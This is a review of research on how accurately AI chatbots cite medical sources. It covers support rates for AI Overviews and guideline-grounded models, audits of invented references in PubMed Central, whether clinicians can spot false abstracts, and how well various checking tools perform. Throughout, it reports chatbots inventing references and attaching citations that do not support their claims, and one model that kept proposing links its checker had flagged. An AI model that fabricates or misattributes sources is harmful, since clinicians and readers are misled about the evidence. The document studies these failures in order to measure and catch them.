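Nobody seems to have rerun SourceCheckup on 2026 models. The nearest equivalent is a study by Agnoli and colleagues, who sent 3,610 health questions to Google between 16 and 18 September 2026. The questions came from HealthBench, OpenAI's set of realistic health conversations. For 96.4% of the questions, Google showed an AI Overview, a summary by its Gemini model that appears above the search results.

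A small language model called HallOumi compared the statements with the cited pages. It could give a verdict on 12,175 cited statements and judged 47.1% of them supported. It was too strict, however. When people checked 100 statements, they judged 67 supported and HallOumi only 54. HallOumi had accepted 51 of the 67 supported statements (76.1%) and rejected 30 of the 33 unsupported ones (90.9%). The usual correction for an imperfect test then gives

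(0.471 + 0.909 − 1)/(0.761 + 0.909 − 1) = 0.567,

or 56.7%. Because the correction rests on only 100 statements, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 45.3% to 68.6%.

The estimate may be slightly generous. Agnoli and colleagues counted a statement as supported if any cited page supported it, even if another would not open. They excluded 2,618 statements because no readable page supported them and at least one other page would not open. Some of those were probably unsupported. Another 4,996 factual statements had no citation.

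One parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview included an instruction to keep the child awake, but none of the cited pages did.

Support is different from accuracy. Agnoli and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 grade the overviews against criteria written by doctors, and found no relationship between an overview's grade and the share of its statements that its sources supported. Overviews without any sources scored about as well as the rest. One possible reason is that Gemini writes much of the answer from memory and then looks for pages to go with it. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* describes work by van Dort and Heuss that fits this idea. They looked inside a model that answers from retrieved documents and found that whether it attached a citation to a statement was separable from whether the statement came from the cited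 passage.

A wrong source is a problem even when the statement is correct, because a doctor who looks in the cited paper for the dose, the patients' ages or the size of the effect won't find them.

### When the model has the right document

Some unsupported statements arise because the chatbot found the wrong page. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) largely removed that problem by giving 14 models the relevant sections of four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. They asked the models 222 questions and told them to follow every claim with a word-for-word quotation that supported it. The table shows results for six of the models, as shares of each model's claims.

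| Model | Has an exact quotation | Quotation supports the whole claim | Support found in quotation or supplied text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

Claude Opus 5 almost never misquoted, but fewer than four in ten of its claims were fully backed by the words it quoted. Most of the others were partly backed. For example, it wrote that a woman should be told about taking low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks of pregnancy to prevent pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. The quotation supported telling her about the aspirin but did not mention 12 weeks. Less often, models strengthened a recommendation, turning "should" into "must", or extended it to patients the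 guideline did not cover.

The last column also counts claims whose missing detail another model found elsewhere in the supplied text. It shows that the larger models' claims were mostly in the guidelines, but their quotations were too short to prove them. Haiku's low figure mainly reflects missing or altered quotations, so it doesn't mean most of its claims were false.

Zhang and colleagues used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to judge support, and two of the researchers judged 70 of the same cases without seeing its verdicts. Their agreement with the model (kappas of 0.86 and 0.81) was about the same as their agreement with each other (0.85). The conditions were close to ideal, though, because the questions had been written from the guidelines. A chatbot searching the web has to find a suitable document first. The lower rate of support for AI Overviews suggests that this step reduces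 support a lot, but the two studies differ in too many ways to say by how much.

### How often do human authors misquote?

Medical researchers have been checking one another's references since the 1980s. They distinguish errors in a reference's details from quotation errors, in which the cited paper does not say what the author claims. (A "quotation" here need not be word for word.)

Baethge and Jergas combined 46 studies covering 32,074 quotations published between 1984 and 2022, nearly all of them before ChatGPT existed. They found errors in 16.9% of the quotations (95% confidence interval 14.1% to 20.0%). In 8.0% the error was major, meaning the claim seriously misrepresented the source. In an example from an early study, a paper stated that immediate memory is intact in Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, and cited sources that never mentioned the syndrome. Minor errors occurred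 in 7.8%, such as writing "42 patients" where the source had 42 abscesses in 40 patients. Many studies also count it as an error to cite a review for a finding that first appeared elsewhere.

*Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) reported a much higher total error rate, 25.4%, because of how errors were counted. Articles cite each reference about 1.56 times on average, but many studies report only how many references they checked. If checkers find 26 errors among 100 references, the rate is 26% of references but only about 17% of the 156 quotations. When Jergas and Baethge adjusted for this in the 28 studies in the 2015 review, the rate fell to 17.0%. They found no change in the error rate over four decades.

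Prestigious journals are only slightly better, and results vary so much between studies that a new one could plausibly find any error rate from 5% to 46%. In an earlier study by Baethge, 95% of the wrong quotations were of intermediate or high importance to the paper's message.

### Errors in clinical guidelines

Jin and colleagues used their checking model, Med-V1, to look for such errors in guidelines, where they could affect treatment. They collected 6,152 guideline articles published between 2015 and 2025 and extracted about 57,000 statements that each cited a single source. Med-V1 compared each statement with the source's title and abstract.

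| Verdict | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Source supports the statement, strongly or partly | 54.2% |
| Neither supports nor contradicts it | About 41% |
| Partly contradicts it | 3% |
| Strongly contradicts it | 2% |

Two reviewers then examined 100 of the contradictions, 50 partial and 50 strong, and confirmed 32. In the rest, the statement was too vague to judge, the abstract may have left out something in the full paper, Med-V1 was wrong, or there was another explanation.

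The 32% is a share of the flagged cases, not of all guideline citations. Med-V1 flagged about 1,600 partial and 1,100 strong contradictions. We would expect about 700 real contradictions among the 57,000 pairs (1.2%) if all 32 confirmed cases were strong, and about 1,000 (1.8%) if all were partial. This range does not account for the uncertainty from the small sample.

Even that is only part of the guidelines' error rate, because the reviewers did not examine the pairs that Med-V1 had passed or called neutral. A source that never mentions the claim, like those in the Korsakoff's example, would count as neutral. This omission probably explains much of the gap between these percentages and the 8.0% major error rate in the meta-analysis.

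Of the 32 confirmed errors, 17 concerned whether a treatment works. One guideline stated that leg exercises before knee replacement improved physical function 12 weeks after surgery. The small trial it cited found no lasting benefit over those 12 weeks.

### Chatbots and human authors compared

Human reference lists also contain many small mistakes. *Technical editing of research reports in biomedical journals* (Wager and Middleton, 2021) reports a median error rate of 38% for reference details. The next table compares the human figures with roughly matching ones for chatbots. The first two chatbot figures come from Bernstein and colleagues' test of ChatGPT-5 on orthopaedic guidelines, and the third comes from AI Overviews.

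| Fault | Human authors | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Publication does not exist | Rare before chatbots | At most 7.1% of references |
| Real publication, wrong or missing details | 38% of references | 47% of real references |
| Real publication, statement not supported | 16.9% of quotations | About 43% of cited statements |

In the middle row, the difference is small and could come from the strict marking of ChatGPT-5's references.

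The last row shows a larger gap, and even the low end of the interval for AI Overviews, 31%, is nearly twice the human rate. But people checked the journal articles, while a program checked the overviews, which mostly cite web pages. SourceCheckup's 30% is harder to compare because it covers every statement in an answer, even those without their own citation, whereas the journal studies cover only cited statements. Chatbots probably do misattribute claims more often than medical authors, but measuring the difference would require reviewers to check both kinds of text on the same subjects without knowing which is which.

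The first row shows a difference in kind, because a human author who misquotes a paper has usually at least had a real one in mind, and a reader who opens it can see what it says. *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles* (2017) opens with a warning from Franz Ingelfinger, a former editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, that cited sources may be "misquoted, inapplicable, unreliable and occasionally even imaginary". Imaginary sources do seem to have been occasional. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* inspected references that matched no record and traced their steady level before 2023 to formatting faults and to works missing from the main databases.

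## What happens when invented references reach clinicians and journals?

Journals have published thousands of invented references since 2023, and publishers have so far acted on very few of the affected papers. The effect on patients is much less clear. Doctors are not good at telling false medical abstracts from true ones, but those who warn about harm from invented references do not identify any patients who were harmed.

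### The audit in *The Lancet*

According to CBS News' *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*, Maxim Topaz of Columbia University began looking for invented references after an AI app he was using to polish one of his own papers inserted one. It got through several layers of peer review before an editor caught it.

His team then audited 2.5 million open-access PubMed Central papers from January 2023 to 18 February 2026 and published the results in *The Lancet* in May 2026. The papers contained 125.6 million references. The team checked only the 97.1 million that had a PMID and left out the other 23% (HealthDay, *Audit Study Reveals Fabricated References Used in Number of Medical Papers*, 2026).

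Suppose a paper cites "Blood pressure levels and cognitive decline" and gives a PMID that belongs to an article on orthodontics. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes how the audit would deal with it:

1. A program retrieves the record for the PMID and measures how closely it resembles the reference. Here the two clearly differ.
2. Several filters remove false alarms, such as a real title that the authors had abbreviated.
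3. The program searches for the title in PubMed, CrossRef, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. If it finds the paper, the reference merely has the wrong identifier. If it finds nothing, the reference counts as invented.

The team flagged 4,046 references in 2,810 papers as invented. They estimated the method's precision at 91%, so about 360 of those references may be real.

In 2023, one paper in 2,828 contained at least one invented reference. This rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 by early 2026, about ten times the 2023 rate. The number of invented references rose even faster, from about 4 to 56.9 per 10,000 papers, because the average number in each affected paper also rose, from about 1.1 to 1.6.

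The team found only one or two invented references in 2,564 of the 2,810 affected papers (91%). Topaz told ThePrint that many of these were probably honest mistakes by authors who had not checked what an AI tool gave them (*1 in every 277 biomedical papers worldwide has a fake citation*, 2026). A few papers had many more. In a 2025 article on ways of rerouting urine after surgery, 18 of the 30 references that the team checked were invented, and all 18 fitted the narrow subject and named real urologists.

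The audit can't show that a chatbot wrote any particular reference. The team also considers deliberate misconduct and paper mills (businesses that sell fraudulent or poor manuscripts) as possible causes. They found the same two authors on 11 papers in one surgical journal, which together contained 15 invented references on subjects as different as gene editing and gut bacteria.

The timing suggests that chatbots are the main cause. The rate stayed flat through 2023 and rose sharply from mid-2024. The team attributes the delay to the 100 to 200 days journals take to publish a paper, but 200 days after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 was June 2023. Their explanation works only if most authors who took references from chatbots started doing so in late 2023 or after.

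### A second estimate, about twenty times higher

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* reports a far larger number for the same archive. It counts only the rise in unmatched references since before chatbots, rather than identifying individual invented references. For example, if 1% of references had no match in 2021 and 1.27% had none in 2025, the estimate for 2025 would be 0.27%.

That is the estimate for PubMed Central in August 2025, or about 8,140 invented references in one month. The *Lancet* audit found half as many in more than three years. The rates for three preprint servers, which post manuscripts before peer review, were 0.21% for bioRxiv (biology), 0.39% for arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computing) and 1.91% for SSRN (social sciences and law). If the trends continued to the end of the year, the four collections together gained 146,932 invented references in 2025.

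*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) compares the two methods in detail. The table gives the main differences for PubMed Central. The audit's rate in the last row is converted from 51.3 invented references per 10,000 papers, using an average of 39 checked references per paper.

| | Audit in *The Lancet* | *LLM hallucinations in the wild* |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 2.5 million, 2023 to early 2026 | 374,807 (a random 10%), 2020 to 2025 |
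| References checked | Those with a PMID | Academic references, with or without a PMID |
| First sign of trouble | PMID and reference disagree | Title matches no record |
| What it counts | Individual invented references | Rise in unmatched references since before chatbots |
| Rate in 2025 | About 0.013% (end of year) | 0.27% (August) |

The PMID requirement probably accounts for much of the gap. Many authors leave the number out of their references, and publishers can add it later only for papers they can find, so invented references are probably concentrated in the 23% that the audit skipped. If a little over 1% of those were invented, the overall rate would be 0.27%, and the two studies would agree.

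The audit may also have missed invented references among those it checked, so its total is best read as a minimum. Its filters were meant to prevent false accusations, and the team estimated how many flagged references were truly invented but not how many invented ones went unflagged, a limitation also noted in Practical Neurology.

The higher estimate could be too high or too low. It attributes the whole rise in unmatched references to chatbots, so it would be too high if authors had also begun to cite more reports, websites or very new papers that the databases lack. Before a last check in Google Scholar, 1.54% of all references had no match, so even a modest change in how many go unmatched for such ordinary reasons would matter when the excess is only 0.27%. The estimate could also be too low, because the method does not count real titles with invented authors as fabricated and accepts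 badly spelt titles as matches. For this reason, the study calls its figures a likely lower bound.

The true rate for PubMed Central in 2025 is probably between the two, and nearer the higher one, because the audit's blind spot is so large. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) mentions a third estimate, from *Nature*, that tens of thousands of 2025 publications across all fields might contain invalid AI-generated references.

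### Why the published rates are so much lower than in chatbot tests

Even 0.27% is far lower than the rates found in chatbot tests. Topaz and colleagues tested 26 models without web search and found that 55.4% of their answers were invented references.

The two kinds of rate have different denominators. A chatbot test divides by the references that a chatbot wrote, while an audit divides by all the references in all the papers, most of which people found in the usual ways. Roughly,

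published rate = *c* × *f* × *m*,

where *c* is the share of published references that started as chatbot suggestions, *f* is the share of those suggestions that were invented, and *m* is the share of inventions that nobody removed before publication. If chatbots invent 20% of the references that authors ask them for, and authors miss half of the inventions, a published rate of 0.27% means that about 2.7% of references began as chatbot suggestions. These inputs are only illustrative, since nobody has measured *c* or *m*.

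*c* can be low even when chatbots are very widely used. Topaz and colleagues cite an estimate that 89% of biomedical papers published at the end of 2025 showed signs of AI-assisted writing. Most of that help may be with wording, which normally doesn't change the reference list, though Topaz's own experience shows that it sometimes does.

The formula also explains how invented references in published papers can increase while chatbots improve. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* suggests that the rise began in mid-2024 because chatbots had by then gained search and research functions that collect citations. Search lowers *f*, but if it leads many more authors to take their references from a chatbot, *c* may rise by more than *f* falls.

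### What journals catch

Peer review removes few invented references. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions in PubMed Central and found that 85.3% of the nonexistent references remained. The true rate could be lower, because some of these references may be real works missing from the databases, which journals would have no reason to delete.

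A journal's prestige offers little protection. Rates of invented references were clearly lower in the most influential tenth of journals in PubMed Central and higher in the least influential tenth, but among the rest they varied between 0.11% and 0.24% with no steady trend. The authors' experience matters more consistently. Senior authors on affected papers in PubMed Central had published 27.4% fewer papers before 2023 than those on similar unaffected papers, and small teams had higher rates than large ones. Someone new to a field is less likely to notice that they have never come across a familiar-looking paper.

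Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the papers with invented references when Topaz's team did its audit, according to Columbia Nursing's own announcement, *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026). About 45 papers had received any response. Many of the others were only months old, and their publishers may not have known about the problem. The share with a response should have risen since then if publishers have followed the team's advice to screen old papers and correct or retract those whose conclusions are affected.

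How severely journals should respond is still disputed. *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct* rules out plagiarism, because there is no real author to steal from. Fabrication and falsification normally concern data, which references usually aren't. But the article argues that an invented reference could count as misconduct in papers where references function as data. Systematic reviews are an obvious candidate, since the studies they include are their evidence.

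Uncorrected references can also spread. Authors copy from one another's reference lists, and Google Scholar creates entries for works it has found only in other papers' citations. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* found a growing number of such entries that lead to no real publication. A reader who looks up an invented title may therefore find it listed and conclude that the paper exists.

### Can clinicians spot an invention?

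The closest test concerns invented findings, not invented references. *ER Doctors Would Act on Fake AI Abstracts* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a study from the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* in which 20 emergency doctors and trauma surgeons at four German hospitals each read four abstracts written by GPT-5. Half of the abstracts made accurate claims, and the rest made deliberately false ones with plausible explanations. The doctors said whether they would act on each abstract.

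| Abstract | Would act | Would not act |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate (40 ratings) | 31 (78%) | 9 |
| False (40 ratings) | 23 (58%) | 17 |

The abstracts that doctors would act on were accurate 57% of the time (31 of 54), barely more than the 50% expected from picking abstracts at random. The doctors were 1.35 times as likely to act on an accurate abstract as on a false one (95% confidence interval 0.98 to 1.85). The study's 80 ratings are too few to determine whether the doctors were guessing or had a moderate ability to tell the difference.

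Yesil blames polished writing for misleading doctors. The doctors gave higher marks for accuracy, precision and structure, but not for grammar, to the abstracts they would act on. They may have rated those abstracts higher because they already believed them. The study had no badly written abstracts for comparison, so it could not show that polish was the cause.

It was also a survey about hypothetical decisions. In a hospital, a doctor who doubted a surprising result could look for the full paper or ask a colleague.

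Style doesn't reveal much about where a text came from, either. In *Confidence without consensus*, eight urologists read 60 abstracts, four for each of 15 real studies. One of each four was by the original authors and three were by AI models. The urologists recognised 49.3% of the AI-written abstracts, about what guessing would achieve, and 40% of those by Claude Sonnet 4.6. All four versions described the same real data, so the experiment didn't test whether urologists could detect falsehoods.

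Chatbot errors can mislead even doctors trained in AI. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult GPT-4o. The researchers inserted serious errors into the advice offered to one group and left the other group's advice free of errors. About 70% of the physicians consulted GPT-4o, and the group offered flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

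None of the three experiments asked clinicians to pick out the invented references from a list of real and invented ones. We expect they would do badly from the list alone, because an invented reference offers even fewer clues than an abstract, but would do well if they looked each one up. How many they catch in practice would therefore depend mainly on how often they look references up.

### Do clinicians check?

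No survey seems to have measured how often clinicians open the references a chatbot gives them. *The Verification Gap* comes closest. It examined how aware medical trainees and professionals in Pakistan are of AI hallucinations and how they verify AI output, but it covers AI use in research, not patient care.

The number of references doctors open also matters. Invented references tend to cluster in particular answers, as they did in the orthopaedic test of ChatGPT-5, so a doctor who finds one has good reason to check the rest of the list.

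It is also unclear how many doctors turn to chatbots for evidence. *The Verification Gap* describes a rapid spread of AI tools in medical research, but the uses include editing and drafting, and someone who only wants a paragraph polished has little reason to rely on a chatbot's references. Researchers could answer both questions with the search logs of a tool such as OpenEvidence, which would show what doctors asked and which references they clicked on.

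### Documented harm and feared harm

Thousands of papers contain invented references. Topaz says in the Columbia announcement that other papers already cite some of the invented references from the paper with 18, and that some appear in systematic reviews that inform care. Review articles were also more likely to be affected, at 16.7 per 10,000 against 10.6 for other papers. Longer reference lists may partly explain the difference. The Decoder's *AI hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines* reports that it still worries the team because guideline writers often rely on reviews.

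There is less evidence about guidelines themselves. Topaz told CBS News that invented references "will end up in those guidelines", but this is a prediction. A news article reposted on the blog Awesome Capital (2026) reports him saying that they are already turning up there in further analysis, but gives no count or example. Guidelines also misquote real papers, a problem that is better documented so far.

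Harm to patients from invented references is so far feared but not documented. In *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, Seifi and Seyfi worry that an intensive care doctor could act on a randomised trial that never took place. Jung, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Citation integrity in the AI era*, warn that invented or unsupported citations may distort estimates of risk and recommendations for treating liver and digestive diseases. Topaz told CBS News that a doctor "could be making decisions around treatment based on studies that never existed". None of these warnings identifies a patient whose treatment changed because of an invented reference. The *Lancet* audit examined papers, not medical records, so it couldn't have found such a patient.

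An invented trial is unlikely to distort a careful meta-analysis, because the reviewers need the paper itself to extract its results. The risk is greater if they let an AI tool extract the results too. Narrative reviews and the background sections of guidelines are more exposed, since their authors can cite a paper they have never opened. An invented reference can do harm most directly when a doctor asks a chatbot about a dose, sees a trial cited for it and doesn't look the trial up.

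Even then, the advice harms the patient only if it is wrong, and a chatbot can attach an invented reference to a correct statement. Harm from an invented reference would also be hard to trace, because an investigator would need to know that the doctor had consulted a chatbot, what it had answered, and that the doctor would have chosen differently without the reference.

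## Which checks catch invented references, and how well do they work?

The most reliable check is to search for the title and compare the authors and journal with a real record. Opening the identifier is quicker, but some invented references have working identifiers. Asking the chatbot again or running a checking program also saves time, but both miss some invented references and reject many real papers.

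### The identifier

Most readers will first check the DOI or PMID, if there is one. In *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, the neurocritical care study, 54.1% of the invented references had no identifier, compared with 26.0% of the real ones. The study's counts also let us split the real references into accurate and inaccurate ones.

| References | Number | No identifier |
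|---|---|---|
| Real and accurate | 135 | 14% |
| Real but inaccurate | 80 | 46% |
| Invented | 85 | 54% |

A missing identifier therefore suggests that the model either got a real paper's details wrong or invented the paper, but it doesn't show which. The usefulness of this check also depends on the model, since DeepSeek-V3 gave an identifier for all eight references it invented.

Of the 39 invented references that had an identifier, 36 had a wrong or broken one and three had one that worked. Those three presumably led to other papers, since the papers they described did not exist. A reader who checked only that the link opened would have accepted them. This risk is greatest with a bare PMID, because almost any plausible number belongs to some paper.

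Kim and colleagues tested a DOI lookup by itself on part of their set of real and faulty references. It caught only 21.8% of the faulty ones and wrongly flagged 4.3% of the real ones. Some faulty references had a working DOI but a wrong title or author list, and others had no DOI.

### The title, the authors and the claim

If the identifier is missing or leads elsewhere, the reader can search for the title and, if that fails, for the authors. In the mental health study, *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, Linardon and colleagues searched several databases by title and author before checking the journal issue and the publisher's website.

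The cited journal issue is the most decisive source to check, because its contents page lists everything in it. Xu and colleagues used the same approach for a reference to a paper from a 2021 computing conference. They didn't find the paper in any database or in the conference's complete proceedings.

A failed title search alone is weaker evidence that a reference is invented. Xu and colleagues also found a reference to "Twin-systems for explaining ANNs using CBR", by Kenny and Keane, that had no match in Google Scholar or a computer science index. After a longer search they found the real paper, by the same authors at the same conference, under a much longer title. A search can also make an invented reference look real. Another reference appeared in Google Scholar, but only because other papers had cited it. Its volume and pages did not fit the journal, and the journal's archive contained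 no such paper.

An unfinished search doesn't show whether a reference exists. When Allaf and Ozcan rechecked doubtful DOIs, they recorded one as absent only if both CrossRef and the DOI resolver reported that it did not exist.

After finding the paper, the reader still has to compare the chatbot's statement with the abstract, and often with the full text. Jung and colleagues recommend that journals check first whether the paper exists, then whether the reference's details are right, and then whether the paper supports the claim. They think software can help pick out doubtful claims but that people must judge them. They suggest that journals on liver and digestive diseases give priority to references behind decisions such as how often to repeat a scan, whom to transplant and which cancer treatment to choose. A clinician short of time can likewise begin with the reference that would change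 the treatment.

### Asking again, or asking several models

When someone repeats a request, real references tend to recur and invented ones tend to change. Naser sent each prompt three times to each of the ten models and also compared answers across models. In the table, "real" means that the reference passed the audit's strict matching threshold.

| How often the reference appeared | Real |
|---|---|
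| In one of a model's three answers | 28.6% |
| In two or three of the answers | 88.9% |
| From one model only | 16.5% |
| From two models | 87.4% |
| From three or more models | 95.6% |

A model will usually give the same correct title each time if it learned the reference well, but may give a different one each time if it is making the reference up.

Suppose a user collects three independent answers from a chatbot and keeps only the references that appear in at least two of them. If a reference has a chance *p* of appearing in any one answer, it appears at least once with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)³ and at least twice with probability *p*²(3 − 2*p*). Dividing the second probability by the first gives the share of the references seen that the user keeps.

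| Reference | Chance per answer | Appears at least once | Appears at least twice | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous paper | 60% | 94% | 65% | 69% |
| Obscure real paper | 20% | 49% | 10% | 21% |
| One particular invented title | 5% | 14% | 0.7% | 5% |

The rule removes nearly all the invented references, but also about four in five of the obscure real papers, which may be the only relevant ones for a rare disease.

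Xu and colleagues found the same pattern in computer science. They scored how consistently each reference appeared in repeated runs, and average scores were as high as 0.58 for real references but no higher than 0.23 for invented ones. The papers that recurred most often were famous, such as the one on U-Net, a method for analysing medical images.

Naser's percentages may overstate how well the method works, because they may include the task in which every model chose papers from the same supplied list. If so, some of the agreement comes from models copying the same real titles. But the strict threshold rejects many real papers with garbled titles, so more than 28.6% of the references that appeared once probably exist.

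The answers also have to be independent. A user should start a new conversation each time, since a model can copy a reference from its own earlier answer. The models should also come from different developers. The titles from GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano overlapped far more than those from most other pairs (0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.15 to 0.25), so agreement between these two is weaker evidence that a reference is real.

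### A classifier that reads only the reference

Naser also trained a program to sort references by their text alone, using 27 features such as title length, the number of authors, the year and whether the reference has a DOI. References that failed the audit's check listed slightly fewer authors than the others (1.81 against 2.07) and contained "et al." much less often (5% against 22%).

The best version had an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.876. This is the chance that the program rates a randomly chosen failed reference as more suspicious than a randomly chosen verified one, so 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin and 1 is perfect. When Naser tested the program on models whose references it had not seen in training, the average AUC fell to 0.834, ranging from 0.672 for Kimi K2.5 to 0.916 for GPT-4o-mini.

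This classifier is good enough to decide which references to look up first, but not to accept or reject one. The version with an AUC of 0.876 classified 79% of references correctly, compared with 58% for labelling every reference real. It was also trained on the audit's labels, which count many real papers as hallucinated. It will lose one of its main clues if a chatbot writes out full author lists.

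### Link checkers

Rao and colleagues turned their test for dead and invented links into a small program called urlhealth. They let three models use it while answering 435 questions, so each could replace its bad links before finishing.

| Model | Dead links without the tool | With the tool | Links the tool could not classify |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% | About 10% |
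| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 20.2% |

The last column matters because the tool can't get past paywalls or sites that block automated visits. When the team tried 600 unclassified links in a real browser, 89% led to a working or access-restricted page. If the other 11% were dead, about 2% of all Claude's links were dead but not counted as such. The paper also reports that 1.8% of GPT-5.1's final links were probably invented, which contradicts the total of 0.6% dead links. The true figures may therefore be somewhat above 1%, but the improvement is still large.

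The model has to act on the tool's results, though. GPT-5-nano used the same tool but kept proposing links the tool had flagged, in some cases through 14 rounds of correction. In the end, 7.5% of its final links did not work. A link that works may also lead to the wrong paper.

### Language models as judges

Asking a chatbot whether references are real worked poorly in one test. Xu and colleagues gave 13 models 50 valid and 50 invalid references, one at a time, with search switched on. The average accuracy was 38%, and 12 of the 13 models accepted fewer than half of the valid references. GPT-5 accepted only 8 of the 50. Baidu's ERNIE had the highest accuracy (56%), but it did so by rejecting almost every reference, including 44 of the valid ones.

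An average below 50% is worse than guessing, which suggests that something besides poor judgement went wrong. The references may have been unusually hard, or some replies may have contained no usable verdict.

Newer models did much better in the test by Kim and colleagues, but their false alarm rates varied greatly. The models in the first six rows worked without lookup.

| Checker | Faulty references caught | Real references wrongly flagged |
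|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.6% | 15.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6% | 16.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.7% | 22.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% |
| GPT-5.1 with database lookups | 96.7% | 47.8% |

Letting GPT-5.1 search databases increased its false alarms. It tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no match, although every database lacks some real papers. Kim and colleagues recommend flagging a reference only when several databases lack it or when its details contradict a record. They got the best results by running a rule-based program first and passing only the uncertain cases to a language model. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the second stage, the combination caught 99.0% of faulty references and wrongly flagged 3.7% of real ones. But they had developed the program alongside the test, so they treat these figures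 as an upper limit on performance.

GPT-5.1's false alarm rate rose from 41.1% to 75.9% on references from 2024 and 2025, because it often treated unfamiliar papers as fake. The two Claude models, which have later training cutoffs, showed no such rise. All these results come mainly from machine-learning papers, and most of the faulty references were deliberate alterations of real ones, so the rates in medicine could be different.

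### Ready-made checking tools

Badalova and Mayr tried five free tools on 104 references from three documents. They had checked each reference by hand and found 33 with problems, including wrong details and papers that do not exist.

| Tool | Problems caught, of 33 | Real references wrongly flagged, of 71 |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
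| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

The tools that caught nearly every problem also flagged about half of the good references. Some of these false alarms occurred because a tool misread the reference in a PDF before searching for it. Results also depend on which databases a tool searches. HalluCiteChecker uses three that mainly cover computing, physics and mathematics, while Hallucinator is the only one of the five tools whose listed sources include PubMed.

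A tool's advertised success rate can hide false alarms. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) describes a checker tested on 100 references, all known to be invented. This test can't reveal false alarms, a limitation noted in the paper, and a tool that flagged every reference would get a perfect score. The checker's results also varied from one run to the next.

### A worked example

Suppose a chatbot gives ten references and has a fabrication rate of 10%, so that on average one is invented and nine are real. A check catches 91% of invented references and wrongly flags 16% of real ones, which is roughly how the two Claude models performed. On average:

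- It catches 0.91 invented references and misses 0.09.
- It wrongly flags 9 × 0.16 = 1.44 real references and accepts 7.56.
- The user is left with 7.65 accepted references, of which 0.09 (1.2%) are invented.
- Of the 2.35 flagged references, only 39% are invented.

The next table shows the same calculation for a DOI lookup and for CheckIfExist, using their rounded rates. The calculation assumes each check catches invented references as often as faulty references in general.

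| Check | Caught | Wrongly flagged | Flagged per ten | Invented, of those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0 | 10% |
| DOI lookup alone | 22% | 4% | 0.6 | 8.3% |
| Language model | 91% | 16% | 2.4 | 1.2% |
| CheckIfExist | 94% | 48% | 5.3 | 1.3% |

CheckIfExist leaves about the same share of invented references as the language model but flags more than twice as many references for a manual search. A user who deletes the flagged references without searching for them loses almost half of the real papers on the list.

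These are averages, and invented references tend to come in clusters. The language model misses an invented reference 9% of the time when it is the only one in a list. If a list contains five and the model judges each independently, it has a 38% chance (1 − 0.91⁵) of missing at least one.

False alarms become a much bigger problem when inventions are rare. If *f* is the fabrication rate, *h* the share of inventions caught and *a* the false alarm rate, the share of flags that are correct is

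*hf*/(*hf* + *a*(1 − *f*)).

At *f* = 10% this gives the 39% above. At 0.27%, the higher estimate for papers in PubMed Central, it gives 1.5%, or about one correct flag in 66. A journal that rejected papers on such a flag alone would nearly always accuse authors wrongly. Xu and colleagues' more selective program flagged 2,530 of 2.2 million references in published papers, but just over half of the flagged references were valid. Sixteen research assistants took about a month to check them.

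### At the bedside, in a search and in a manuscript

A doctor with a patient waiting can't look up ten references, but can usually look up the one the decision depends on. That means finding the paper by its title and checking that the abstract covers the right kind of patient, treatment and outcome. If the paper doesn't turn up in a few minutes, the statement has no known source, and a guideline or an established reference work is a safer basis for the decision. A tool that searches medical papers, such as OpenEvidence, makes invented references less likely, but the doctor still has to check that the paper supports the advice.

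For a literature search, a chatbot's references are more useful as starting points than as a finished list. Each real paper supplies authors, subject headings and further references to use in a proper database search. Filtering by repetition or agreement is a poor idea here, because it removes the little-cited papers that a thorough search is meant to find. A person can look up ten or twenty references by hand, so an automatic checker adds little.

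A manuscript needs the strictest check, because other people will rely on its references. Seifi and Seyfi advise researchers to verify every reference from a chatbot in more than one database, whichever model supplied it. Authors can avoid most copying errors by importing each record from PubMed or the publisher instead of pasting the chatbot's version, and they should read the passage they cite. Automatic tools are worth running on a long list if someone looks up the references they flag.

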